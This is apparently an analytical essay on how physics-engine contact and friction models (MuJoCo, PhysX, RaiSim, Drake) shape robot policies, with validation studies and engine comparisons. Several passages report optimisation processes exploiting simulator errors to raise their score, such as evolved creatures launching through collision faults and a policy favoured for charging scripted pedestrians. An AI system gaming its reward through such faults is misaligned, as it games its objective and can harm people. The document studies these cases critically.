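Physics engines also contain deliberate inaccuracies. MuJoCo makes contacts artificially soft so that its solver can find a single answer quickly. If robots trained with it walk well, that doesn't show that real floors are soft in the way MuJoCo models them.

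One reply is that this problem isn't specific to simulation. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that computer simulations raise few new philosophical problems and that most of the supposed ones are variants of old ones. Physicists have reasoned about frictionless planes and massless strings for centuries, so Winsberg's example is not unusual. But we still can't infer that a model is true from its success, since the assumption of a frictionless plane is also false.

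Winsberg's argument supports the imprint view less than it may seem to. Programmers design artificial viscosity so that its falsehood has little effect on the flow away from the shock, which is usually the part they want to know about. Likewise, a policy trained with a false contact equation can work well on real floors. The argument undermines the inference from "the robot walks" to "the engine's equations are true", but it doesn't settle whether the robot can walk or on how many kinds of ground.

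### Knowledge, convenience, judgment and accident

The word "assumption" is too broad, because a policy can inherit four different things from the people who built its simulation, and only some of them are grounds for complaint.

Knowledge, here, is a truth about the world that someone wrote into the engine. The strength of gravity is an example, and it determines how far ahead a shoved robot must put its foot. A person supplied the number, but it would be odd to call the resulting step a human quirk. A laboratory at Brown University (2026) makes a similar point about three-dimensional space, which some researchers dismiss as a hand-crafted assumption. The lab replies in a post that objects do move in three dimensions, and that people should distinguish this physical fact from how a computer represents it.

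Some departures from the truth are conveniences, which engineers accept because they make the computation faster or more stable. MuJoCo's softness is one example, and another was the rule in Cheney's simulator that gave small bodies long time steps.

Engineers rely on judgment when no measurement settles which values to simulate. An engineer who trains a robot on friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.0 has judged that it won't have to cross wet ice. Even when values are randomized, someone has to decide which distribution is reasonable. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, says that randomization can reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but that a reasonable distribution of values for friction and bounciness is still critical.

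An accident is something nobody decided. Sims, for example, neither intended nor knew that knocking two corners together would launch a creature into the air.

The same line of code can belong to different categories for different people. PhysX's rule against bouncing at low speed is a convenience for the developers who wrote it, but its effect on a robot's footsteps is an accident for an engineer who has never heard of the rule. Defenders and critics of simulation agree that policies inherit knowledge. The imprint view adds that convenience, judgment and accident also shape the skill, and that one can't tell from a policy's behaviour alone which of them produced it.

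All four normally concern matter and machines. An engine's friction equations, for example, contain no assumptions about how people behave. But a simulation may include human figures if the robot has to move through a crowd or help a patient. Someone scripts where those figures walk and how they react, and the script contains assumptions about human behavior. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy that heads straight for them arrives sooner without penalty. Training then favors policies that rely on this error, just as it would favor policies that rely on a simulated floor with too much grip, and the resulting robot can harm people in its way.

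### Whether fixing bugs answers the argument

Defenders can reply that exploits like those of the twitching swimmers are bugs, and people fix bugs. The record largely supports them. After Sims patched the faults, creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The makers of NERO closed their loophole, and the robots went around the walls. Lehman and colleagues call such cases "unintended debugging", since a search that exploits a fault also reveals it. Researchers can also use noise, as Nick Jakobi did in the 1990s, to keep evolving controllers from relying on unrealistic details.

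In one case in the collection, William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, which is impossible but had a very low energy in the model. The physicists patched the model, and the next search found arrangements that had excellent energies but violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Each patch removes the error that the search has found, and the search then exploits whichever remaining error improves its score most.

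Researchers can also fix only the exploits they notice. Creatures that leap like grasshoppers are easy to spot, and so are bombers that stop without any braking force. But a walking policy that gains 3 percent in speed from an error in simulated friction looks like a slightly better policy. Researchers therefore fix the absurd exploits first and may miss the plausible ones. Tests on a real robot can catch some of those, but only in the conditions that the team tries.

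Fixing a simulator's flaws involves human choices too. To stop their creatures from vibrating across the ground, Cheney's team increased the damping at contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the calculation of the time step. These changes made the motion more realistic, but somebody had to decide how much damping was enough, and that decision, rather than the unintended flaw, shaped the creatures that evolved afterwards.

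The reply is weakest against conveniences, which are known compromises rather than bugs. Developers keep them because the engine would be slower or less stable without them. Changing parameters may not remove them either. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) distinguish mismatches in parameters, such as mass and friction, from mismatches that no setting captures, such as complex aerodynamics and tire behaviour.

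### Where the two views part

Both sides accept the mechanics of free motion, and defenders can grant that training exploits simulator errors that raise the reward when it can reach them. They disagree about contact and friction. If the equations for these are close to laws of nature, a policy trained on them learns mostly real physics, but it learns engineers' simplifications if the equations were chosen more for being easy to solve. The two sides also disagree about how large the errors are. Feedback can correct for small ones, so it matters how far simulated contact departs from measured contact and whether different engines err in the same direction.

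Engineers often fit the motor model to recordings of the real machine. A defender can count the fitted model as physics learned from measurement, while a critic can take the need for it as a sign that the physics people wrote down was not enough. Defenders also expect that randomizing the simulation over a wide enough range of conditions will stop a policy from depending on any single guess. Critics answer that an engineer chose the range and which properties to vary.

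## How far the contact and friction equations are laws of nature

Engineers usually model contact by starting from three rules for rigid bodies that touch at points. Each rule is physically reasonable, but together they form a hard mathematical problem, and the main training engines all relax at least one of them.

### Three rules for rigid contact

The Signorini condition covers pushing and separating. Let N be the normal force, which acts at right angles to the touching surfaces, and let u_N be the speed at which the two bodies move apart. While the bodies touch,

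N ≥ 0, u_N ≥ 0, N · u_N = 0

The floor can push a foot but can't pull it, and the foot can't move into the floor. The floor also can't push on a foot that is already lifting off, a requirement mathematicians call complementarity.

Coulomb's law limits friction. If F is the sideways force and μ is the friction coefficient, then

|F| ≤ μN

The permitted forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone called the friction cone. A larger μ makes the cone wider.

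The maximum dissipation principle, which Jean-Jacques Moreau formulated, determines the friction once a contact slides. Friction then removes energy as fast as Coulomb's limit allows, so it acts at full strength and directly against the motion:

F = −μN · u_T / |u_T|

where u_T is the sliding velocity.

While an object is still, Coulomb's law sets only the upper limit on friction, and the actual friction depends on every other force on the object. For example, if a block presses on a floor with 100 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the limit is 50 newtons. If the block is pushed sideways with 30 newtons, friction supplies exactly 30 and the block stays put. If the push grows to 60 newtons, friction supplies 50 and the remaining 10 accelerate the block at about 1 metre per second squared.

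### Why the rules are hard to solve together

A contact point can stick, slide or separate, and the equations for each state are simple. But the state depends on the velocity at the end of the time step, the velocity depends on the contact forces, and the forces depend on the state. A humanoid standing on two feet, with four contact points per foot, has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible combinations of states, and the solver has to find a consistent one at every time step.

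Optimization methods could search efficiently if the problem were convex, because every downhill path would then lead to the same lowest value. The midpoint between any two permitted solutions would also have to be permitted, but complementarity violates this condition. A contact may push with 10 newtons without separating, or separate at 1 metre per second without pushing. Complementarity forbids the midpoint, where the contact would push with 5 newtons while separating at half a metre per second.

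For frictionless contact, the difficulty can be avoided because, as MuJoCo's developers point out, the correct forces are also the solution of a convex problem. This doesn't work with friction, because the normal force limits the friction force, which in turn changes the normal force. When a slanted leg strikes the ground, for instance, friction at the foot tends to rotate the leg, which presses the foot down harder or lifts it. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the result as two interleaved convex problems, each of which depends on the other's solution.

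According to MuJoCo's developers, hard contact with friction is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They concede that this is about the worst case and that solvers often find an answer quickly in practice.

The contact and friction equations can also have more than one solution. For example, a box at rest stays still whether its corners press outward against the floor with equal and opposite friction forces or don't press outward at all. The engine's numerical method determines which forces it outputs. Le Lidec and colleagues call the extra forces that cancel out "internal forces" and warn that they may not match the readings of a real force sensor, though they don't affect the motion.

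### What each family of engines gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues sort the contact models in common use by the rules they preserve.

| Contact model | Engines | Signorini condition | Coulomb's round cone | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | ODE, Bullet, DART, PhysX | Kept | Given up | Given up |
| Convex cone | MuJoCo, Drake | Given up during sliding | Kept | Kept |
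| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | Kept | Kept | Given up |
| Full nonlinear problem | Mostly research solvers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

#### Linear complementarity and PhysX

The linear complementarity approach replaces the round cone with a pyramid, usually one with four faces. The flat faces turn the friction limit into a few linear inequalities, and mathematicians have studied problems of that form since the 1960s. But the pyramid makes friction depend on direction.

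For the block above, the cone allows up to 50 newtons of friction in every direction, so the permitted sideways forces fill a circle with a radius of 50 newtons. The formula that Le Lidec and colleagues give for this family replaces the circle with a square that just encloses it. Friction can then reach 50 newtons toward the middle of each side, but 70.7 newtons toward the corners.

The square also changes the direction of friction, because friction that removes as much energy as possible tends toward a corner. If the block slides 10 degrees away from one axis, friction exerts 50 newtons along each axis. The combined force of 70.7 newtons points 35 degrees away from directly opposing the motion, so the block's path curves. More faces reduce the error but require more computation.

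If the axes stay fixed relative to the floor, a policy can exploit the extra grip by having the robot push off diagonally, where it can push 41 percent harder before its foot slips.

Le Lidec and colleagues place PhysX in this family and list its default solver as projected Gauss–Seidel, which Bullet, ODE and DART also use. The algorithm takes one contact at a time, calculates the force that would be right if all the other forces stayed the same, and trims that force to the permitted limits. After it has gone through every contact, it starts another round. An engine can stop after any number of rounds and use the forces calculated so far, which helps when thousands of simulated robots have to advance together. But the forces are not guaranteed to settle on a correct answer. The group tested its own implementation, so its results show the weaknesses of the method but do not measure PhysX itself.

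Isaac Lab's *Solver Transitioning*, a guide to moving from PhysX to the solver derived from MuJoCo, lists the shape of the friction cone as one of the settings to choose. Changing solvers therefore changes how the simulation departs from the three rules.

#### The convex cone in MuJoCo and Drake

MuJoCo and Drake change the complementarity condition so that the whole problem becomes convex. In place of N · u_N = 0, the model requires only that the total contact force be perpendicular to the total contact velocity:

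N · u_N + F · u_T = 0

For a sliding contact, friction has strength μN and points against the motion, so F · u_T equals −μN|u_T|. Substituting this gives

u_N = μ|u_T|

The floor now pushes on a body that is moving away from it, which the Signorini condition forbids. In a single time step of length h, the body rises by

h · μ · |u_T|

and then stays at that height for as long as it slides at the same speed, because the engine counts the existing gap toward the separation that the equation demands. With a step of 5 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.8 and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 4 millimetres. A 1-millisecond step reduces it to 0.8 millimetres. The gap disappears when the contact sticks, so a foot that never slips is unaffected.

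This formula assumes hard contact. In MuJoCo, contacts are soft and by default generate force only while two bodies overlap, so a sliding body rises out of its overlap with the floor instead of hovering 4 millimetres above it. The developers acknowledge that slip can't begin without some motion away from the surface, and they call such effects "numerically small yet undesirable". They also say that friction in their model may not be maximally dissipative, although the table lists maximum dissipation as a principle that the convex family keeps.

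In return, the convex problem has a single best answer that standard methods reliably find. Le Lidec and colleagues say MuJoCo's and Drake's solvers are robust and guaranteed to converge, and that researchers still disagree about whether the floating matters for robotics.

MuJoCo can use the round cone, but its default is a pyramid, according to its *XML Reference*. MuJoCo builds this pyramid from forces that all lie within the cone, so the square sits inside the circle. Friction on the block again reaches 50 newtons along either axis, but only 35.4 along the diagonal. A policy would therefore learn that the block slips under 29 percent less force when pushed diagonally than it should, which is a safer error than too much grip. According to the reference manual, the round cone is "a better model of the physical reality", but the pyramid sometimes makes the solver faster and more robust.

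#### RaiSim and direct solvers

RaiSim's method starts from the convex problem and adds the requirement that a sliding contact must not separate. The permitted forces then lie on the ellipse where a plane cuts the friction cone, so the solver only has to search over one angle. Before this search, the solver must estimate which contacts are sliding. To do so, it first computes the force that would hold the contact still. If the contact would separate without any force, the solver sets the force to zero. Otherwise, it treats the contact as sticking if the holding force lies inside the friction cone and as sliding if it does not.

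Wrong guesses can leave the algorithm stuck. Even when the guesses are right, the friction it finds doesn't point directly against the motion. RaiSim had early success with real four-legged robots despite these flaws.

Other solvers attempt the full problem with all three rules. The staggered projections method computes the normal forces with friction held fixed, then friction with the normal forces held fixed, and repeats. It usually converges in about five rounds, but nobody has proved that it always will, and each round takes a lot of computation.

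### Sliding and stacked cubes

Le Lidec and colleagues compared the models by implementing them all in one program with the same mechanics and collision detection. They started a cube sliding along a flat plane, where it should travel in a straight line and lose energy at a rate that the three rules determine exactly. With the pyramid, the cube drifted sideways. With the convex cone, it bounced up and down, and its energy differed clearly from the correct values. RaiSim's method came closer but removed too little energy. Only the full nonlinear model closely matched the expected energy.

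The group then dragged a 1-kilogram cube with a force that grew from 0 to 20 newtons over one second. The friction coefficient was 0.4. By the three rules, the cube should start to slide at 3.9 newtons and reach about 6.5 metres per second, which is fast for a robot's contact. At that speed, the formula for floating gives a gap of 2.6 millimetres with a 1-millisecond time step. The convex model's error grew in proportion to the time step, as the formula predicts. RaiSim's cube slid faster than it should have.

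The researchers also recorded the forces at the cube's four corners. Before the cube moved, the solvers that treat one contact at a time produced internal forces that stretched it. Once the cube began sliding, these forces disappeared in the full model but persisted in RaiSim's model. A solver that handled all the contacts together produced no such forces, even while the cube was at rest.

Stacking tests the solver more than the contact model. The group put a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. Every method that solved the contacts one by one failed to converge within 10,000 rounds and broke the complementarity rule, including the solver that had matched the correct energy in the sliding test. Methods that solved all the contacts at once, including the type of solver MuJoCo uses, performed well. So an engine can use the right equations and still compute forces that violate them.

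A mass ratio of a million is far outside ordinary robotics, and the errors shrank as the masses became more equal. Engine makers still know the problem. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations*, a chapter in the manual of the AGX engine, warns that mass ratios can cause trouble for iterative solvers, and AGX by default uses a direct solver for everything except friction. CoppeliaSim's *Physics engine differences*, part of the manual for a simulator that offers several engines, lists support for realistic masses as a feature of some engines, including MuJoCo. It also says that users will often have to tune the default settings "for stability or realism".

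The contact models differ most when something slides. The choice of model therefore hardly changed a simulated quadruped's walking speed on flat ground with good grip, but it did change the speed on bumpy, slippery ground.

### MuJoCo's contact settings

MuJoCo softens contacts by adding a small positive number R to the equation for each one, and it uses a virtual spring and damper to push overlapping bodies apart. Users can adjust the softness through three settings or keep the defaults.

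The solref setting normally holds two numbers, a time constant and a damping ratio. The time constant, 0.02 seconds by default, determines how quickly the contact force is meant to remove an overlap. The damping ratio is 1 by default, which closes the overlap as quickly as possible without a bounce.

The second setting, solimp, holds five numbers that determine the impedance d, a value between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the contact can resist. By default, d rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at an overlap of 1 millimetre. The last two numbers shape the curve between those values. MuJoCo then computes

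R = Â · (1 − d) / d

where Â measures how easily a force at the contact point accelerates the bodies. It is large for light bodies and small for heavy ones.

For a constant impedance, MuJoCo's manual gives the depth to which a resting body sinks:

depth = a · (1 − d) · τ² · ζ²

Here a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, τ is the time constant and ζ is the damping ratio. With the default values, the depth for a body under gravity is between 0.2 and 0.4 millimetres.

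The body's mass doesn't appear in the formula because MuJoCo adjusts the stiffness of the contact to the inertia of the bodies. Gravity accelerates all bodies equally, so a 1-kilogram block and a 100-kilogram block sink equally far into the same simulated floor. On a real rubber mat that behaved like a simple spring, the heavier block would sink a hundred times as far. Users can also enter stiffness and damping separately, which the manual recommends for fitting a simulation to measurements, but MuJoCo still scales the stiffness they enter with inertia.

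The time step also limits how stiff a contact can be. A shorter time constant makes a contact stiffer, but if a user chooses one shorter than two time steps, MuJoCo by default replaces it with two time steps to keep the simulation stable. In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added an optional integrator, still under development, that stays stable with stiffer contacts but adds damping.

Softness affects friction too. A soft contact has no sideways spring, only a damper, so a foot under a steady sideways load creeps even when the load is well within Coulomb's limit. If the load would accelerate the foot at 2 metres per second squared without friction, the manual's equations give a creep of about 2 millimetres per second, or 12 centimetres per minute, with a round cone and otherwise default values.

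Increasing the impratio setting, which is the ratio of friction impedance to normal-force impedance, reduces this creep without raising the friction coefficient. The default is 1. At 100, the foot would creep about a hundred times more slowly.

A discussion of a robot model in MuJoCo Menagerie, a collection of ready-made models, shows how such numbers reach a training run. A user noticed that the model of Google's four-legged Barkour robot left out impratio, while the other quadruped models set it to 100. The reply said a coming release would support the setting. The user also pointed out that the model's impedance kept rising until the overlap reached 31 millimetres, which seemed larger than the foot. The foot was actually 35 millimetres across, so the softness extended through almost all of it. The model of another quadruped, the Unitree A1, used the same numbers.

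MuJoCo's rule for combining friction coefficients is also easy to miss. Friction depends on a pair of surfaces, but the engine stores a coefficient for each body and normally uses the larger of the two. If a foot has a coefficient of 1.0 and the floor has 0.2, the engine uses 1.0. An engineer who randomizes the floor between 0.2 and 1.0 and leaves the foot at 1.0 would train every simulated robot with the same friction, unless someone had given the floor a higher priority.

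#### How the defaults spread

Newton describes materials in its own way, so its main rigid-body solver translates every model into MuJoCo's terms. An earlier edition of Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* guide explains that the solver converts a material's stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's solref parameter. If either number is zero or negative, the solver ignores both and uses MuJoCo's default solref values of 0.02 and 1.

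MuJoCo's manual describes zero damping as the way to make a perfectly elastic collision, but a Newton user who entered a stiffness with zero damping to get a bouncing ball would have got a contact designed not to bounce. *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, describes a related problem in which a sphere hardly bounced under Newton even though its material had the highest restitution, 1.0. This is one person's experience with one release, but anyone who expected the setting to work would have trained a robot on the wrong collisions without a warning.

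According to the current edition of Newton's guide, unset solver options take MuJoCo's defaults, except for the integrator, so the friction pyramid is also the default in Newton's MuJoCo solver. The guide also lists changes to the robot model, including that the solver ignores joint speed limits and treats a cup as solid unless someone has split it into convex parts.

Genesis, a separate engine, follows MuJoCo's conventions for solref and solimp. It also scales stiffness by inertia so that, according to Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, light and heavy bodies "respond consistently". Because MuJoCo, Newton and Genesis share a treatment of contact, a policy's success in all three is little evidence that the treatment is right.

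### Whether softness is physics or a numerical trick

Le Lidec and colleagues object to the way MuJoCo sets R. A real material has a compliance, which is how much it gives under a certain force, and a simulator could use that value. MuJoCo instead derives R from the inertia of the bodies, which they say has "no physical justification" without strong assumptions that real contacts don't meet. They say MuJoCo does this to make the problem easier to solve and its solution unique, and they conclude that its softness is a "numerical trick" that impairs the simulation. When they added softness to the contacts of a simulated standing robot and pushed it sideways, its feet oscillated along the floor instead of staying still.

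MuJoCo's developers regard both hard and soft contact models as approximations, and they don't accept hard contact as the standard for judging their own model. They argue that every real material deforms and that engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch the world soft on purpose. A compressed rubber foot keeps pushing against the ground while it springs back, so it pushes and separates at the same time, which violates the strict complementarity rule. The developers also expect an object that has sunk slightly into a soft surface to rise a little when it starts to slide, as it does in their model.

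The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Le Lidec and colleagues note that physical compliance and numerical regularization enter the equations in the same way. Whether R represents a material or is a numerical aid for the solver depends on how its value was chosen, and they credit Drake with a more physical way of choosing it.

The group has the better case on that point, because light and heavy blocks don't sink equally far into any ordinary material. MuJoCo's developers show that contacts should be soft, but not that they should be soft in this way or by this amount. They also acknowledge that they simplify soft materials by assuming that each one regains its shape before the next contact. If a finger presses into foam, pulls back faster than the foam recovers and presses again, the second push should meet a dent, which MuJoCo leaves out.

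The cube tests, however, don't show which model is more realistic, because their reference was the solution of the three rules, not the motion of a real cube. They measure how far each engine departs from ideal rigid contact. For a metal block on a steel plate, that is probably close to the engine's real-world error, but for a rubber foot on grass, the ideal itself is wrong by an unknown amount. Le Lidec and colleagues call the three rules hypothetical and open to discussion, but maintain that experiments generally support them and that they are arguably better than the relaxed versions.

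Some of the rules hold more widely than others. Solid objects don't pass through each other, and any engine that let them would be wrong about every robot. The rule that contacts never pull fails for sticky surfaces, and MuJoCo has an adhesion setting for them. The rule that friction directly opposes sliding fails for an ice skate, which glides forward easily but resists moving sideways. MuJoCo can represent this by giving a contact different friction coefficients in different directions.

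Coulomb's law is an empirical summary of how dry surfaces usually behave. Unlike the equations for a swinging leg, it is not derived from the basic laws of motion, which is why Le Lidec and colleagues call it phenomenological.

Coulomb's law can produce contradictions when combined with perfectly rigid bodies. In Painlevé's paradox, a rigid rod slides along a rough surface, and at certain angles either no finite contact force satisfies all the rules or several different ones do. The paradox doesn't arise with real rods because they bend a little. MuJoCo's developers use it as an argument for soft contact, and it does show that the rules for hard contact can't be exactly true. Engines that keep contacts hard avoid the paradox by advancing in finite time steps, so the meaning of their equations depends on the step size.

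## How simulated contact compares with measured contact and between engines

Testing how well an engine reproduces real collisions, and not just ideal rigid contact, requires recording real objects and trying to predict their motion. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) observed in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* that little such work existed and that roboticists mostly judged the realism of contact by eye. They tested engines on a tossed cube and a robot landing from a jump.

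### A tossed cube

Acosta and colleagues tested MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake against recordings of 550 tosses of an acrylic cube, 10 centimetres wide, onto a wooden table. For each toss, the engine started from the cube's recorded position and velocity and predicted the rest of the motion. The researchers searched for the friction coefficient, stiffness and damping that gave each engine the smallest average error. At the time, Drake computed contact forces with a nonlinear spring and damper instead of the convex cone.

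| Engine | Best-fitting friction coefficient | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

These errors are small for an object that tumbles, lands on its corners and slides. But the rotation errors varied greatly from toss to toss, with standard deviations of about 20 degrees. The real cube rebounded at about an eighth of its impact speed, which lifts it only about 3 millimetres after an impact at 2 metres per second. Drake and Bullet produced even less bounce. This hardly mattered in most tosses, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and it came to rest on a different face, which can change the final orientation by 90 degrees.

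MuJoCo's errors had a different cause. Its contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, and the cube lost energy more slowly than in the other engines. The team could correct this for a single toss by changing the settings, but no change improved the average over all the tosses. The error therefore seems to come from the form of the equations, which a user can't change through the settings.

Acosta and colleagues measured the real friction coefficient by tilting the surface and got 0.18. The error in all three engines was sensitive to friction, but none of them worked best with that value. Under Coulomb's law, a cube sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 28 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.18. It would slide 51 centimetres with Drake's fitted value and only 14 with Bullet's. The team suggests that each contact model needs its own value to make up for the effects it leaves out.

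A friction coefficient that compensates for other errors may work only for the motion it was fitted to. Suppose a gripper with two wooden fingertips has to hold the same cube, which weighs 0.37 kilograms. With Bullet's fitted coefficient of 0.36, each finger needs to press with about 5 newtons. With the measured coefficient of 0.18, each needs about 10. A policy that learned to hold the cube in Bullet with the fitted coefficient could therefore drop it in reality, even though that coefficient gave the best predictions of tosses. Using the measured coefficient in Bullet would make the grip safer but the toss predictions less accurate.

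The team also considered Isaac Gym but left it out because users couldn't adjust the softness of its contacts at the time and its accuracy on the tosses was "quite poor". However, another group had already used Isaac Gym to train a policy that worked on a real legged robot. An engine that predicts a tumbling cube badly can evidently still be good enough for learning to walk, since a walking robot, unlike the cube, can adjust its course at every step.

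### A robot landing from a jump

Acosta and colleagues ran a test closer to walking, using 22 real jumps by Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Cassie. They started each simulation from the robot's state just before landing, applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot, and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 milliseconds around the impact. Because they replayed the torques instead of running the controller, feedback could not mask errors in the contact model. They left out Bullet because it had no setting for motor inertia.

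Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis well, including how it changed during the impact. A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. The friction coefficient hardly mattered either, because the feet didn't slip. The team concluded that engineers don't need to identify contact parameters extensively. This is reasonable for stiffness, but the cube results show that friction matters once something slides.

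The agreement concerned the robot's bulk motion. The team's error measure gave most weight to body movement and very little to toe movement. They also shifted the recorded pelvis height by up to 2 centimetres so that the simulated feet would touch the ground at the right moment.

Some landings had large errors in both engines, whatever the contact settings. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robot twisted more severely than the real one. The team attributes this to both engines representing contact by points. A single point can push on the foot and apply friction, but it can't resist twisting about itself the way the patch of contact under a real foot can.

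### How much real friction varies

Even a perfectly fitted friction coefficient relies on the assumption that a single number can describe friction between two surfaces. Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016), in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, collected data that test this assumption. A robot arm pushed objects across flat surfaces with a thin rod while sensors recorded the objects' positions and the force of the push. The team varied the surface material, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. According to *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, the dataset contains more than a million samples.

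In one part of the experiment, the robot repeated the same push 2,000 times on each of four materials: plywood, polyurethane and the hard plastics ABS and Delrin. It pushed a rectangular block 15 centimetres at 2 centimetres per second, then dragged it back to the middle. The block's paths, relative to where it started, fanned out, and on some materials they split into separate bundles. If friction were uniform and equal in all directions, the block should have followed the same path every time.

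Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced much of this spread to the direction of sliding. The block never returned to exactly the same orientation, so each push crossed the surface at a different angle. The block's rotation during a push closely followed that angle, with some remaining noise. Wear also contributed on ABS and Delrin, where friction changed over hundreds of pushes across the same area.

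The randomness therefore came mostly from not knowing the details, and the two researchers call the variability explainable but inevitable in practice. An engine with one friction coefficient can at best predict the average push. MuJoCo lets users set different coefficients for different directions, but someone would have to measure them for each surface and again after it had worn, which is impractical for every floor a robot might walk on.

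The robot's way of collecting data also distorted the results, so a measured dataset, like a simulator, can carry its makers' choices. The robot dragged the block back by a ring mounted off-centre, which tended to turn the block toward a few orientations. On plywood, for example, most pushes began near one angle, so a model fitted to those data would have much less information about the others.

These were slow pushes of flat objects, so they don't show how much friction varies under a running foot. They do limit how accurate we can reasonably expect an engine to be. If identical pushes end differently in reality, a policy has to tolerate variation in friction, however good its simulator is.

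### A rigid box and real cardboard

In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with an object that didn't fit its simulated model. Their two-armed robot had to turn a cardboard box of about 61 by 46 by 30 centimetres. From a single human demonstration, they generated thousands of successful variations in simulation, including recoveries from disturbances, and trained a policy to imitate them. The simulated box was rigid, with a friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2.

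In the fastest task, a flip that takes less than half a second, the policy succeeded in 93 percent of 40 simulated attempts and 82 percent of 40 real ones. The difference of about four attempts could be chance. A policy trained only on copies of the demonstration shifted to new box positions succeeded in 35 percent of attempts on the real robot. Practice in recovering from errors therefore affected success far more than the remaining gap between simulation and reality did.

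Most of the real failures across the team's four tasks were unexpected slips, which Dai and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in friction and softness. Real cardboard compresses under the robot's hands and its edges become rounder, which reduces the grip and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back. If a dent tilts the surface under a hand by 10 degrees, a push that was perpendicular to the surface and needed no friction now slips unless the friction coefficient is at least 0.18. The box can slide if the grip was already using most of the available friction.

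An engineer can lower the simulated friction coefficient to represent a weaker grip, but changing it cannot make a rigid box dent. The team reports no measurements of the cardboard's friction or deformation, so their explanation is an inference. The real coefficient may have been below 0.8, which would also cause slipping.

### Engines under the same controller

Comparing engines with each other takes fewer resources than comparing them with reality. The results are easiest to interpret when engineers design the controller from a model of the robot instead of training it in an engine, because the controller can't have adapted to any engine's errors. If the same controller produces different motions in two engines, the engines or their settings are responsible.

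In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. They disclose that they developed MuJoCo. They measured self-consistency, meaning how little an engine's results change with the time step. For each engine, they used a run with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond as the reference and measured how far runs with longer steps departed from it. MuJoCo departed least on all four of their main test systems, often by a wide margin. It wasn't always the fastest, and it was the slowest of the five at simulating 27 loose capsules falling on a floor.

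A simulator can be self-consistent and still inaccurate. Erez and colleagues excluded errors in the model itself because measuring them requires data from a real system. In MuJoCo, for example, light and heavy blocks sink equally far into the floor with any short time step, so a test of self-consistency can't reveal the problem. The ranking also depends on the task, since the convex contact model was more sensitive to the time step than the other models in the sliding-cube test by Le Lidec and colleagues.

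The grasping test is more directly relevant to robots. A simulated hand and arm with 35 joints gripped a capsule while the arm swung, and a simple controller pulled each finger joint toward a fixed position. The longest time step at which the hand kept its grip was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. The researchers couldn't include Havok in this test.

The hand held the capsule in all four engines when the time step was short enough. With a longer step, the researchers write, the engines effectively simulate different physics, in which the hand drops the capsule. Someone training a policy with the longer step might blame the policy for a failure that the time step caused. The figures are for software from more than a decade ago. PhysX, for example, ignored Coriolis forces at that time, which the researchers considered reason enough not to use it for accurate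 robotics.

Some controllers are so robust that the choice of engine hardly matters. Erez and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a walking controller called SIMBICON performed similarly in ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex. They avoided such controllers in their own tests because a robust controller could hide differences between the engines.

Le Lidec and colleagues simulated Solo-12, a small quadruped, and found that the choice of contact model affected the results in some conditions but not in others. They used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the robot and then corrects the plan. On a flat floor with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot reached nearly the same speed with every contact model. Its feet mostly stuck to the ground, and the contact forces came close to satisfying all three rules for rigid contact.

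On ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged. The feet slid, and RaiSim's method and the convex cone both make approximations during sliding. The solver for the full nonlinear model sometimes ran out of iterations before it found an answer, so its result was not a perfect reference either.

Since only the contact models and their solvers differed, this comparison isolates the effect of contact better than a test of complete engines would. But the researchers changed the bumps and the friction together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. They also didn't test a real Solo-12 on the same ground, so the comparison doesn't show which speed was right.

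### Moving a learned policy to another engine

In sim-to-sim transfer, roboticists train a policy in one engine and run it in another without further training. The policy may have adapted to the first engine, so a failure in the second can come from the policy as well as from the engines.

#### A quadruped with an arm

In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in Isaac Gym to control the legs of a Unitree B1, a large quadruped with an arm on its back. They then ran the policy in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo with the arm in a low, middle or high position. In each case the robot received a 23-second series of commands to walk forward and backward, turn, and combine these movements. The table gives the average difference between the commanded and actual speeds, in metres per second for forward motion and radians per second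 for turning.

| Arm position and type of error | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, default friction settings | MuJoCo, impratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, forward | 0.144 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Low, turning | 0.231 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Middle, forward | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| Middle, turning | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| High, forward | 0.163 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| High, turning | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

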